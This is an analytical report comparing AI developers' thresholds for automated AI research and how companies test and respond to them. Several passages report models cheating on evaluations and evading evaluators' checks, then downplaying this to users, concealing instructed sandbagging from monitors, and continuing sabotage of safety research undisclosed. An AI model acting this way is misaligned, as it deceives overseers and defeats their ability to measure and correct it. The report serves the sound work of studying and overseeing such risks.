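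That calculation is right for the lagging indicator, but a model needs to meet only one of OpenAI's two indicators. A superhuman research agent would plausibly appear before six months of fivefold progress had passed, since it is one of the most likely causes of such progress. The critic dismisses this indicator as late because it requires a model to be better than the best human researchers, but it would still be met before the six months ended. The three-year figure is therefore closer to a worst case, in which OpenAI builds such an agent and does not recognise it.

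That worst case is easy to imagine, because OpenAI names no benchmark or method for identifying a superhuman research scientist. For the lagging indicator, OpenAI also does not define a generational improvement, say how to compare one release with another, or give a number of months, and the criticism is strongest on these points.

The critic also argues that a fivefold acceleration might be too small to detect. The research group Epoch has estimated how quickly the algorithms used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, become more efficient. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, roughly a threefold range. Recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely. But a fivefold jump is larger than Epoch's threefold range, so it should show up even on Epoch's measure. It would be hard to confirm the jump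 from a few months of data, and to show that AI caused it.

On self-certification, the post notes that AI self-improvement was the only Tracked Category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator. Outside organisations had tested the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research had checked whether it deliberately underperformed on tests. An outside evaluator could not easily assess self-improvement with an ordinary test, because both the High threshold and the lagging indicator depend on how fast OpenAI's own staff are working, so it would need access to the company's internal records.

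The critic instead proposes a fixed limit on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a person would need. OpenAI would halt development when an independent body found that the horizon had passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. The critic admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary and estimated in May that models would take about two years to reach it. This limit would be much easier to check than OpenAI's wording. But the time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, and a model that can write a competent paper does not necessarily speed up AI progress.

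Nobody from OpenAI defended the threshold in the post's comments. One commenter argued for stopping AI development immediately. The critic agreed that this would be ideal but thought a future limit would be more politically acceptable.

### Google DeepMind: more than a misuse risk

Google DeepMind has two Critical Capability Levels for AI research, and their wording has not changed since September 2025. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress is substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

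The company's February 2025 framework still treated AI research as a misuse risk. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises that version as covering both misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. The idea is that stealing a model with expert knowledge of viruses helps a thief with one kind of weapon, but a thief with enough computing power can use a model that does AI research to build better models. Some of those could have dangerous abilities that the stolen model lacked, and the thief could build them all without the original developer's safeguards.

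Google DeepMind still uses this reasoning to decide how much security to recommend. It warns that automated research in the wrong hands could be catastrophic if nobody can defend against rapidly improving and possibly superhuman systems. It recommends somewhat less security at the acceleration level because it expects the speed-up to come from several models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would not get the full speed-up.

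In version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind gave AI research its own section and added two concerns in addition to misuse. A model that can speed up AI research may also be better at undermining human control, and developers may be tempted to deploy it more widely and at greater risk because it is useful. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) pointed to the model's potential for "undirected action" and to the likelihood that companies would build it into their own development process. A faulty model could then corrupt its successors even if no one had stolen it.

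Version 3.1, from April 2026, puts AI research and misalignment in a single section. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, suggests that the company merged them because they arise in similar ways and need similar safeguards. Google DeepMind now lists misuse alongside misalignment and "structural" risks, meaning harms from how AI changes society. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, the company warns that large gaps in who can automate AI research could destabilise relations between countries.

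Both levels leave important words undefined. The acceleration level gives no figure for "substantially" and no period for the historical rate. It also applies only once the acceleration has happened, so a model capable of causing it would not reach the level until someone had used that capability. The company does set separate alert thresholds to give earlier warning.

The word "any" makes Google DeepMind's automation level ambiguous. The level could require a model to be able to replace every team, including the best, or only one team, which could be the one with the most routine work. Google DeepMind recommends a high level of security for it, which suggests the first meaning.

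Google DeepMind has not reported a model at either extreme. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models were automating some parts of it.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Magic

Microsoft has no separate threshold for AI research. Its Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and Advanced Autonomy, which it defines as the ability to complete expert-level tasks, including AI research, without supervision. AI research fits in this category because the skills a model needs to run a research project alone would also let it run a long engineering or business project. It has to plan over a long period, use software tools, notice when an experiment has failed and try something else.

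A model reaches the High level of Advanced Autonomy either by completing a range of general tasks that would take a person several days, while recovering from complicated errors, or by handling the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert would. The definition does not mention the pace of AI progress.

This gives Microsoft an early warning that is fairly easy to test, since evaluators can time people on the same tasks. But it is a poor measure of how much a model could speed up AI research. A model could reach High by preparing accounts and organising conferences, without having any useful ideas about how to train a better model. Another model might be very good at designing experiments and speed up research a great deal, yet fall short on the general tasks because it needed an engineer to restart it every day.

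Amazon, by contrast, sets only one level, at full automation. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, defines this level as AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of advanced models that would pose a severe risk. Amazon's reason, like Google DeepMind's original one, is what such models could then do, particularly with weapons and cyberattacks. Amazon also acknowledges that automated research could help solve global problems.

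Amazon's single threshold has a clear endpoint but no earlier warning level. If a model did 95% of Amazon's research while people still chose the projects and approved each release, it would remain below the threshold, even though most of the acceleration that worries the other companies might already have happened. Including deployment in the threshold makes this more likely, because a company may keep people in charge of releases for legal or commercial reasons even if a model could handle them.

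Magic set its AI research threshold in July 2024, before Microsoft or Amazon had published a framework. Its capability levels are only illustrative, so they are a weaker guide to when the company would act than the other companies' thresholds. Magic set out to automate research, so its threshold nearly describes its product, while the other five companies would cross an AI research threshold in the course of building general-purpose models.

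### Which threshold would a model cross first?

On the most natural reading of each text, a steadily improving model would cross the thresholds in roughly this order.

| Order | Threshold | What has to be true | What could change its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft, High | The model completes general tasks lasting several days, or most coding tasks at expert level | Uneven ability across different kinds of task |
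| 2 | OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled assistant | How well staff use the model |
| 3 | Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress is substantially faster than in the past | The meaning of "substantially" |
| 4 | Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles | Chip supply and other limits on research |
| 5 | Anthropic, replacement | Models can replace the whole research staff | The cost of running them |
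| 6 | Google DeepMind, automation | Models can replace any research team | The meaning of "any" |
| 7 | Amazon | Models handle everything from research to deployment | Whether people keep a role in releases |
| 8 | OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or progress stays five times as fast for months | Which of the two comes first |

The first two places in the order are the most certain, because a model could cross both thresholds while people still did most of the research. Anthropic's old entry-level threshold would have come soon after them, or perhaps between them. Anthropic has since removed it, which leaves a wide gap in its policy at a stage where OpenAI and Microsoft still have a threshold.

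Anthropic's acceleration threshold should also be reached before OpenAI's lagging indicator, because progress has to double before it can become five times as fast. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic measures progress in AI capabilities as a whole against the best period before AI made a significant contribution, while OpenAI compares the time between model generations with that in 2024. But these different baselines are unlikely to reverse the order, given the wide gap between twofold and fivefold.

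The order in the middle of the table is much less certain because Google DeepMind's framework does not define how large an increase counts as substantial. Its acceleration level comes before Anthropic's if a 50% increase is enough, but after it if a threefold increase is required.

Either replacement or acceleration could also come first. If experiments need large amounts of computing power, a model might be able to replace every researcher at Anthropic without doubling the pace of progress, because the same chips would still limit the work. If computing power is not the main limit, the pace could double while people still supplied the most important ideas. Anthropic counts either one, so it doesn't have to predict which will happen. Amazon's threshold and Google DeepMind's automation level depend on replacement alone.

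Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's replacement tests differ on cost. A model that could replace researchers at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's test but not Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly equal cost. The gap between meeting the first test and meeting the second might be short. If, for illustration, the cost of running such a model halved every six months, it would fall from four times the researchers' cost to the same cost in a year.

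OpenAI's Critical level ranks last only because of its lagging indicator, which is progress five times as fast, sustained for several months. A superhuman research agent could appear well before that, and possibly before a model could take over the routine engineering and coordination that Amazon's threshold includes. Because "superhuman" is not defined, where such an agent falls relative to the replacement thresholds is largely a guess.

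The table omits Magic because its levels are illustrative and don't fix a point at which the company would act. Any ranking of the thresholds is also limited in how well it can predict when companies will cross them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each measure a model against their own researchers, so the same model could replace one company's staff but not another's. Timing also depends on how quickly a company adopts its own models, because Google DeepMind's acceleration level and OpenAI's High level both depend on what a model has done for the company's research. A company that was slow to use a capable model would cross these levels later than a faster-adopting rival whose model was no better.

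## How developers decide whether a model has crossed the line

An AI research threshold describes a model's effect on a company's research, and no benchmark measures that directly. Developers have to infer the effect from scores on research-like tasks, the opinions of their own staff, and records of how much work the models already do. OpenAI publishes mostly task scores. Anthropic also used to rely on them, but its models now pass most of its tests, so its decisions depend more on judgement.

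The table lists the main verdicts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2026. Of the models assessed, only OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed a threshold.

| Month | Model | Threshold | Developer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, entry-level research (since dropped) | Not crossed |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI, High | Not crossed |
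| August | Anthropic's most capable models | Anthropic, replacement or acceleration | Not crossed, with less confidence than before |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, High | Not crossed |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind, acceleration and automation | No significant end-to-end acceleration |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, High | Crossed |
| November | GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI, High | Not crossed |

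### Five research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports five tests of AI self-improvement. These tests first appeared in July, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), where they replaced two older ones. One of these, Monorepo-Bench, measured how well a model could make requested changes to a body of code. It was becoming saturated, with models scoring so high that the results barely distinguished a strong model from a stronger one. The other, OPQA, turned out to include problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions, so earlier results may have understated what the models could do.

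OpenAI explains its reasoning most fully for the debugging test. It expects models to improve at debugging before they improve at research in general, because hidden bugs waste computing power and delay research, and a model can look for them without any new infrastructure. For the test, OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and asked models to find the causes. The test also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without a hint about what to look for.

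GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of 32 bugs out of 41. That was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score but below OpenAI's "indicative threshold", the score at which the test would point towards High. With only 41 bugs, each one is worth 2.4 percentage points. If they are a fair sample of the bugs that OpenAI's researchers meet, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 63% to 88%. A model close to the threshold could therefore score above or below it by chance.

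OpenAI supports its verdict by noting that models still solve only some of the difficult bugs. But the test includes only bugs that someone at OpenAI had already solved, so the company's staff collectively score 100% on all 41. Any one engineer, working alone on other people's experiments, would probably score less. The High threshold refers to a capable mid-career assistant, so a typical mid-career engineer's score on the same bugs would be a more useful comparison.

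Two of the other tests also resemble everyday engineering. One is KernelGen 1P, in which a model writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on a chip. The model's kernel must be correct and faster than a baseline, without tricks such as faking the benchmark. OpenAI reports that Astra "performs strongly".

MLE-Bench Revised consists of 72 machine learning competitions, including a 2025 challenge to model how cells behave. A model can submit up to three answers and see how each one scores. OpenAI then ranks its solution against a pool of strong solutions that it generated with extra computing power, so a model that beats 60% of the pool gets a score of 60. The score measures how close a model comes to what AI can achieve with more computing power, but it doesn't show how the model compares with a human researcher.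 OpenAI considers the revised test more informative than the 2024 original, but already closer to saturation.

### How OpenAI scores training tasks

The remaining two tests ask a model to train other models, which is the nearest OpenAI comes to testing self-improvement itself. In NanoGPT, the model receives one H100, a powerful AI chip, and a program that trains a small language model. It has to change the program so that training reaches a set level of quality as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

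score = (baseline time − new time) ÷ baseline time

OpenAI limits the score to between 0 and 1. If the original program takes 100 minutes and the model's version takes 40, the score is (100 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.6. A version slower than the original scores 0, and a score of 1 would require training that takes no time.

The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it would cut those 100 minutes to about 28. Raising the score from 0% to 50% doubles the speed of training, and raising it from 50% to 75% doubles it again. A small rise in a high score can therefore reflect a big improvement in research skill.

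Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too. OpenAI warns that success on a small training program does not show that a model can design and carry out a full-scale training run, where a mistake might waste weeks of work on many thousands of chips.

PostTrainBench Lite covers the later stage of training, in which developers turn a raw language model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The model being tested gets an open-source base model, one H100, internet access and five hours. It has to choose the training data and the method, run the training, and improve the base model's score on a benchmark of mathematics, coding or the use of software tools. There are twelve combinations of base model and benchmark. The formula compares the improvement with the one that the base model's original developers achieved:

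score = (new model − base model) ÷ (official instruction-tuned model − base model)

Suppose the base model gets 20% on a mathematics benchmark, the official tuned version gets 60%, and the new model gets 50%. The new model's score is then (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.75. OpenAI also limits this score to between 0 and 1, so a new model that got 70% would receive 1, the same as one that only matched the official version. The cap makes sense for judging whether a model is a competent assistant, but it would make the score less useful in testing for OpenAI's Critical level, because a model that far surpasses human developers would get the same score as one that equals them.

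In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were better than GPT-5.5 at choosing data and running experiments on PostTrainBench Lite, but often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. They also sometimes tuned the model they were training too closely to the benchmark, which made it worse overall. These are weaknesses of research judgement, which the other four tests barely measure. None of the five tests requires a model to decide which question is worth studying.

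### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. It rated both models at the same levels for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but only GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess High from "additional informational assessments". In September, OpenAI had listed all five tests together, which made it harder to tell which results could have changed the rating.

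In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had crossed the High threshold instead of dodging the question. OpenAI calls Astra its "first externally released model" to do so, which leaves open whether an unreleased model crossed it earlier. That would matter because the High threshold concerns OpenAI's own researchers.

### A survey of sixteen people at Anthropic

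Anthropic ran short of useful tests before OpenAI did, which helps explain why it struggled to decide in February whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the line. Its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so the decision depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR identified this difficulty when it reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

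Anthropic asked 16 people who worked with Opus 4.6 whether it could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The question closely matched the wording of the threshold, and none of the 16 thought it could. People who work with a model every day notice failures that a short test misses, such as losing track of a project after a week.

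Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a result of 0 out of 16 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 17% of all staff holding the opposite view. A larger staff survey would fix that problem, but the respondents would still work for a company that would face heavier obligations if they said yes, and they would still be forecasting what their own colleagues could build in three months.

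According to METR, Anthropic argued that because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, the risk of its models automating any kind of research was very low. This is a sound argument about replacement, since a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole staff. It is weaker on acceleration, because a model might make every researcher much faster without being able to take over anyone's job.

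METR (2026) published two versions of its review on 8 May. The original reviewed Anthropic's report as METR had received it, and the update covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR recommended that readers use the original. It also looked at evidence from outside the report, including early results for Opus 4.6 on MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. METR could compare Anthropic's account with some independent measurements, but the survey remained the main support for the verdict.

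### Sabotage reports as a second line of argument

Anthropic also argued that its models would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage even if the tests underestimated their research ability. It had tried this kind of argument in a pilot report covering the summer of 2025. Anthropic let METR and an internal stress-testing team read the passages it had removed from the public version, and asked both whether the removals were justified (Anthropic, 2025).

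Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 makes four main claims: experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous hidden goals, testing before release found none, the model was not capable enough to have deceived the testers, and it could not carry out ambitious harmful plans under monitoring without giving itself away in its visible reasoning.

Anthropic supported the last claim partly with a test in which models try to complete a hidden task while a monitor watches them. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. That rate was higher than recent models had achieved, but Anthropic concluded that a model with a real hidden goal would almost certainly give itself away. This reasoning holds best for plans with many steps. If each step had an independent 18% chance of succeeding unnoticed, a three-step plan would succeed about 0.6%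 of the time, but a one-step plan would succeed 18% of the time.

In the sabotage report, Anthropic cites the same survey of 16 people as evidence of the model's limited autonomy, so the report is not fully independent of the capability verdict. If the staff were wrong about Opus 4.6, both arguments would be weaker. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written in April, is a similar report on the company's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview.

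### Anthropic's August verdict

Anthropic now gathers its assessments into general Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. In that edition, Anthropic concluded that its models had not met the AI research threshold and rated the overall risk from automated research as low.

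According to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull, AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, but the company did not believe it had doubled the pace. Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic was below its acceleration threshold by some margin, since even doubling research speed would not double overall AI progress. But the estimate compares Anthropic with a version of itself whose researchers have no AI tools, which nobody can observe. The company could ask staff to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, or have some of them work without it for a while. But staff may guess badly, and people who have built their working habits around AI would probably be slower without it than they were before they had it.

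According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August assessment also covered an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release. Axios also reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do research. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Its case for safety in February had relied on both limited research ability and a very low risk of sabotage, and by August it was less sure of both.

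Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when it later released Claude Fable 5.1. It found the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", which addresses the replacement half of the threshold. On acceleration, it wrote that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. That leaves some uncertainty, because AI may already have made the current trend steeper than the threshold's baselines.

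### Does leading 26% of the research double its pace?

In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August. The estimate is newer than the evidence in the August report. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to reach it, so the figure depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own role.

The 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, which is narrower than the share of code it writes. In June, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. An engineer can have Claude write nearly all the code and still decide what to build, check every result and choose the next experiment. The 26% is therefore closer to what the threshold is about, but it still does not measure speed.

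Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, Claude does its part almost instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days would take 74, so research would move about 1.35 times as fast. That speedup would be easily consistent with the August verdict.

But Claude also helps with the work that people lead. If its help made them one and a half times as fast, the remaining 74 days would shrink to about 49, and research would move about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could therefore be well short of doubling its research speed or could already have doubled it, depending mainly on how much AI speeds up the other 74% of the work, which the 26% estimate does not cover. The rise from about 1% to 26% within the year suggests that a verdict based on evidence up to mid-July could be out of date before the next Risk Report.

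### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's October finding on Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's August estimate both concern AI's effect on the pace of research. High test scores can set off Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, but they alone can't show that a model has reached the acceleration level, which requires a speed-up that has already happened.

Microsoft's High level of autonomy requires different evidence because a model can reach it by completing general tasks that would take a person several days. The closest public measurement is METR's time horizon, which covers only software tasks. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

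METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. In eight-hour days, that is from about a day and a half, which would fall short of "several days", to nearly seven working weeks, which would far exceed it. The critic of OpenAI's Critical level who wanted development to stop at a two-month time horizon would face the same difficulty, because Sol could be close to that limit or far below it.

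Amazon's threshold requires full automation, so the length of the tasks a model can finish is weak evidence of whether it meets the threshold. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report on Sol, METR looked at other test results and at incident reports that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

### What cheating does to a score

A model cheats on a test when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If evaluators count the cheating as failure, the success rate is 30% and the time horizon is shorter than 40 hours. If they count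 it as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If they throw out the four runs, the model succeeded on three of the remaining six, and the horizon is exactly 40 hours.

METR found an unusually high rate of cheating in Sol and did not regard any of its figures as a robust measure of the model's abilities. OpenAI thinks training may have caused the cheating by making the model follow instructions more closely and persist longer, so that it kept looking for a way to finish after the permitted ways had failed.

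AISI saw similar behaviour in a test where it gave models machine learning tasks and told them to aim for impossibly good scores. Sol seemed to anticipate how evaluators might check its work, and sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid those checks. It often described a strategy as cheating in its private reasoning, then played it down or left it out in its report to the user.

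How to count runs in which a model cheats depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A research assistant that fakes its results wastes its colleagues' time, so cheating should count as failure in an estimate of how much a model speeds up research. But a model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so a company that wants an upper limit on the model's abilities should not assume that it couldn't. On PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI gives zero to any run that a second model identifies as cheating, which suits an estimate of research speedup better than an upper limit on ability.

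Shortcuts can also come from careless test design. OpenAI retired a biology test after testing GPT-6 Astra, partly because of a label in the test's software. The model was supposed to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some intermediate versions of the model noticed that the label contained the phrase "single_true" and inferred that only one would bind. OpenAI found this by reading records of the model's work, and a score alone would not have revealed it.

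### Could a model hide its ability?

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. A model could also hide its abilities by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether it would notice sandbagging, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do worse on two tests and conceal this, then checked whether another AI system could detect the sandbagging from Astra's written reasoning.

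One of the two tests was Monorepo-Bench, the coding test that OpenAI had used to assess self-improvement until July. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning detected none of the sandbagging on it. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which could also see the model's actions, detected 2.1%. On the other test, which used multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the reasoning monitor detected less than 11% of Astra's sandbagging but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

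These results show that Astra can hide its sandbagging when instructed to, not that it tends to do so on its own. When OpenAI told it about the monitor without asking it to hide anything, its sandbagging was no harder to detect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had earlier given Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly and found that its accuracy did not fall.

A verdict that a model is below a threshold now depends partly on the assumption that the model tried its best. OpenAI already describes its scores as a lower bound, since better prompts, better tools or further training might bring out more ability. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would lower the scores further. The November verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra is less exposed to this problem, because a model that sandbagged would have been less likely to reach High. That reasoning doesn't apply to the September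 verdict on GPT-6 Astra. The trend is also unfavourable, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was better at evading some monitors, as Mowshowitz noted.

### What outside evaluators check

Outsiders examine AI research ability less often than they examine skills in biology or hacking, and they seldom test the exact threshold a company has set. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported outside assessments of biology by SecureBio and cybersecurity by Irregular, but none of self-improvement. Two months earlier, METR had assessed whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. That ability is close to OpenAI's Critical threshold and far above its High threshold, so METR's assessment did not confirm that Sol was below the High threshold.

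AISI tested whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research if a laboratory used it as a research agent. It found no confirmed sabotage when the model started from scratch. When AISI placed Sol in the middle of work where sabotage had already begun, Sol continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases, and in 76% of those it did not tell the user. AISI advised caution because the scenarios were limited and the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. The results help assess how dangerous a capable research model would be, but they do not measure the model's capability.

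METR has had a broader role at Anthropic. It commented on the pilot sabotage report, reviewed the reasoning behind the February verdict, and tested Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic described the test results as consistent with its own. When tests have saturated, reviewing a company's reasoning is more useful than testing the model, because an outsider can point out that a conclusion depends on 16 opinions even without having a better test. But the reviewer still depends on what the company chooses to measure and share.

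Anthropic's Risk Reports also do not automatically receive outside review. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested a review of the August report but had not. In that report, Anthropic said it had become less confident that its models were below the threshold.

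## What crossing an AI research threshold obliges a developer to do

Two developers announced in November 2026 that they had reached an AI research threshold. Anthropic did so on 10 November in an amendment to its stock market prospectus, and OpenAI followed a week later when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company's framework required it to stop training models as a result.

Anthropic's announcement was about its research as a whole. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based it on forecasts for future models and the overall pace of its work, not on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think this model met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold also covers acceleration that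 Anthropic expects.

When a model crosses an AI research threshold, the frameworks impose up to four kinds of duty on the developer: securing the model's weights, meeting conditions on release, meeting conditions on the company's own use of the model, and halting development. The table omits Magic, whose levels are only illustrative.

| Threshold | Security for weights | Release | Internal use | Halt |
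|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, entry-level research (until February 2026) | Against criminals and most other non-state attackers | Written case on misalignment | The same written case | Pause training until security is ready |
| Anthropic, acceleration (until February 2026) | At least against state-level attackers | Written case expected | The same written case | General promise not to train without safeguards |
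| Anthropic, current | Research projects on stronger security | Risk Reports, sometimes with outside review | Records of all critical development work | Only in two competitive situations |
| OpenAI, High | OpenAI's High standard | None specific to this threshold | None specific to this threshold | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
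| Google DeepMind, both levels | RAND level 3 or 4, as a recommendation | Safety case | Safety case for large-scale use | Possible, not automatic |
| Microsoft, High | Stronger access controls and testing | Further review and safeguards | No separate rule | Pause if the risk cannot be reduced enough |
| Amazon | Stronger security measures | No deployment without safeguards | No separate rule | None specific to this threshold |

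### Anthropic's duties before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the company rewrote the policy, set the strictest written duties. It required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If Anthropic could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, which meant applying stronger safeguards.

Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, a threshold it called AI R&D-4. The standard was meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It excluded state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its staff for security and related work.

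Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. It would give evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment, and monitoring and other safeguards. The affirmative case suited the main threat at AI R&D-4, which was a model sabotaging the company from inside. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safeguards to some models since May 2025, so the affirmative case was the main new duty for those models.

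At AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatic acceleration, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. It thought it might need stronger security than that, and it expected to require an affirmative case at this threshold too.

Neither threshold required the deployment standard that Anthropic applied to a model that could help people make biological weapons. That standard consists mostly of defences against misuse by customers, such as blocking dangerous answers. These defences would have little effect on a model that Anthropic's own researchers used to train its successor.

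If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, the company could use a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no temporary measure was good enough, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to delete weights.

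But the early versions of Anthropic's policy also contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. It widened the exception in a footnote the following year. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

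### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, made the dependence on competitors explicit. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one company stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, keeps this argument but concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

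Anthropic gave three further reasons when it announced the rewrite. First, it had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. It could take precautions when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but that uncertainty made a weak case for asking rivals or governments to act too. Second, governments had moved slowly and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. RAND had written that level 5, the highest level on its security scale, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

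Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels loosely enough that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would undermine the policy's purpose. It instead divided its safeguards into those it plans to achieve regardless of what its rivals do and more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

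The collective-action argument is strongest for expensive safeguards that slow a company down, such as security against a hostile state. It is weaker for the affirmative case, because writing down why a misaligned model is unlikely to sabotage the company takes some staff time but need not let a rival overtake. Anthropic could have kept that duty without solving the competition problem. Its Risk Reports may include much of the same analysis, but the company no longer promises to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

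### What Anthropic now plans and what it only recommends

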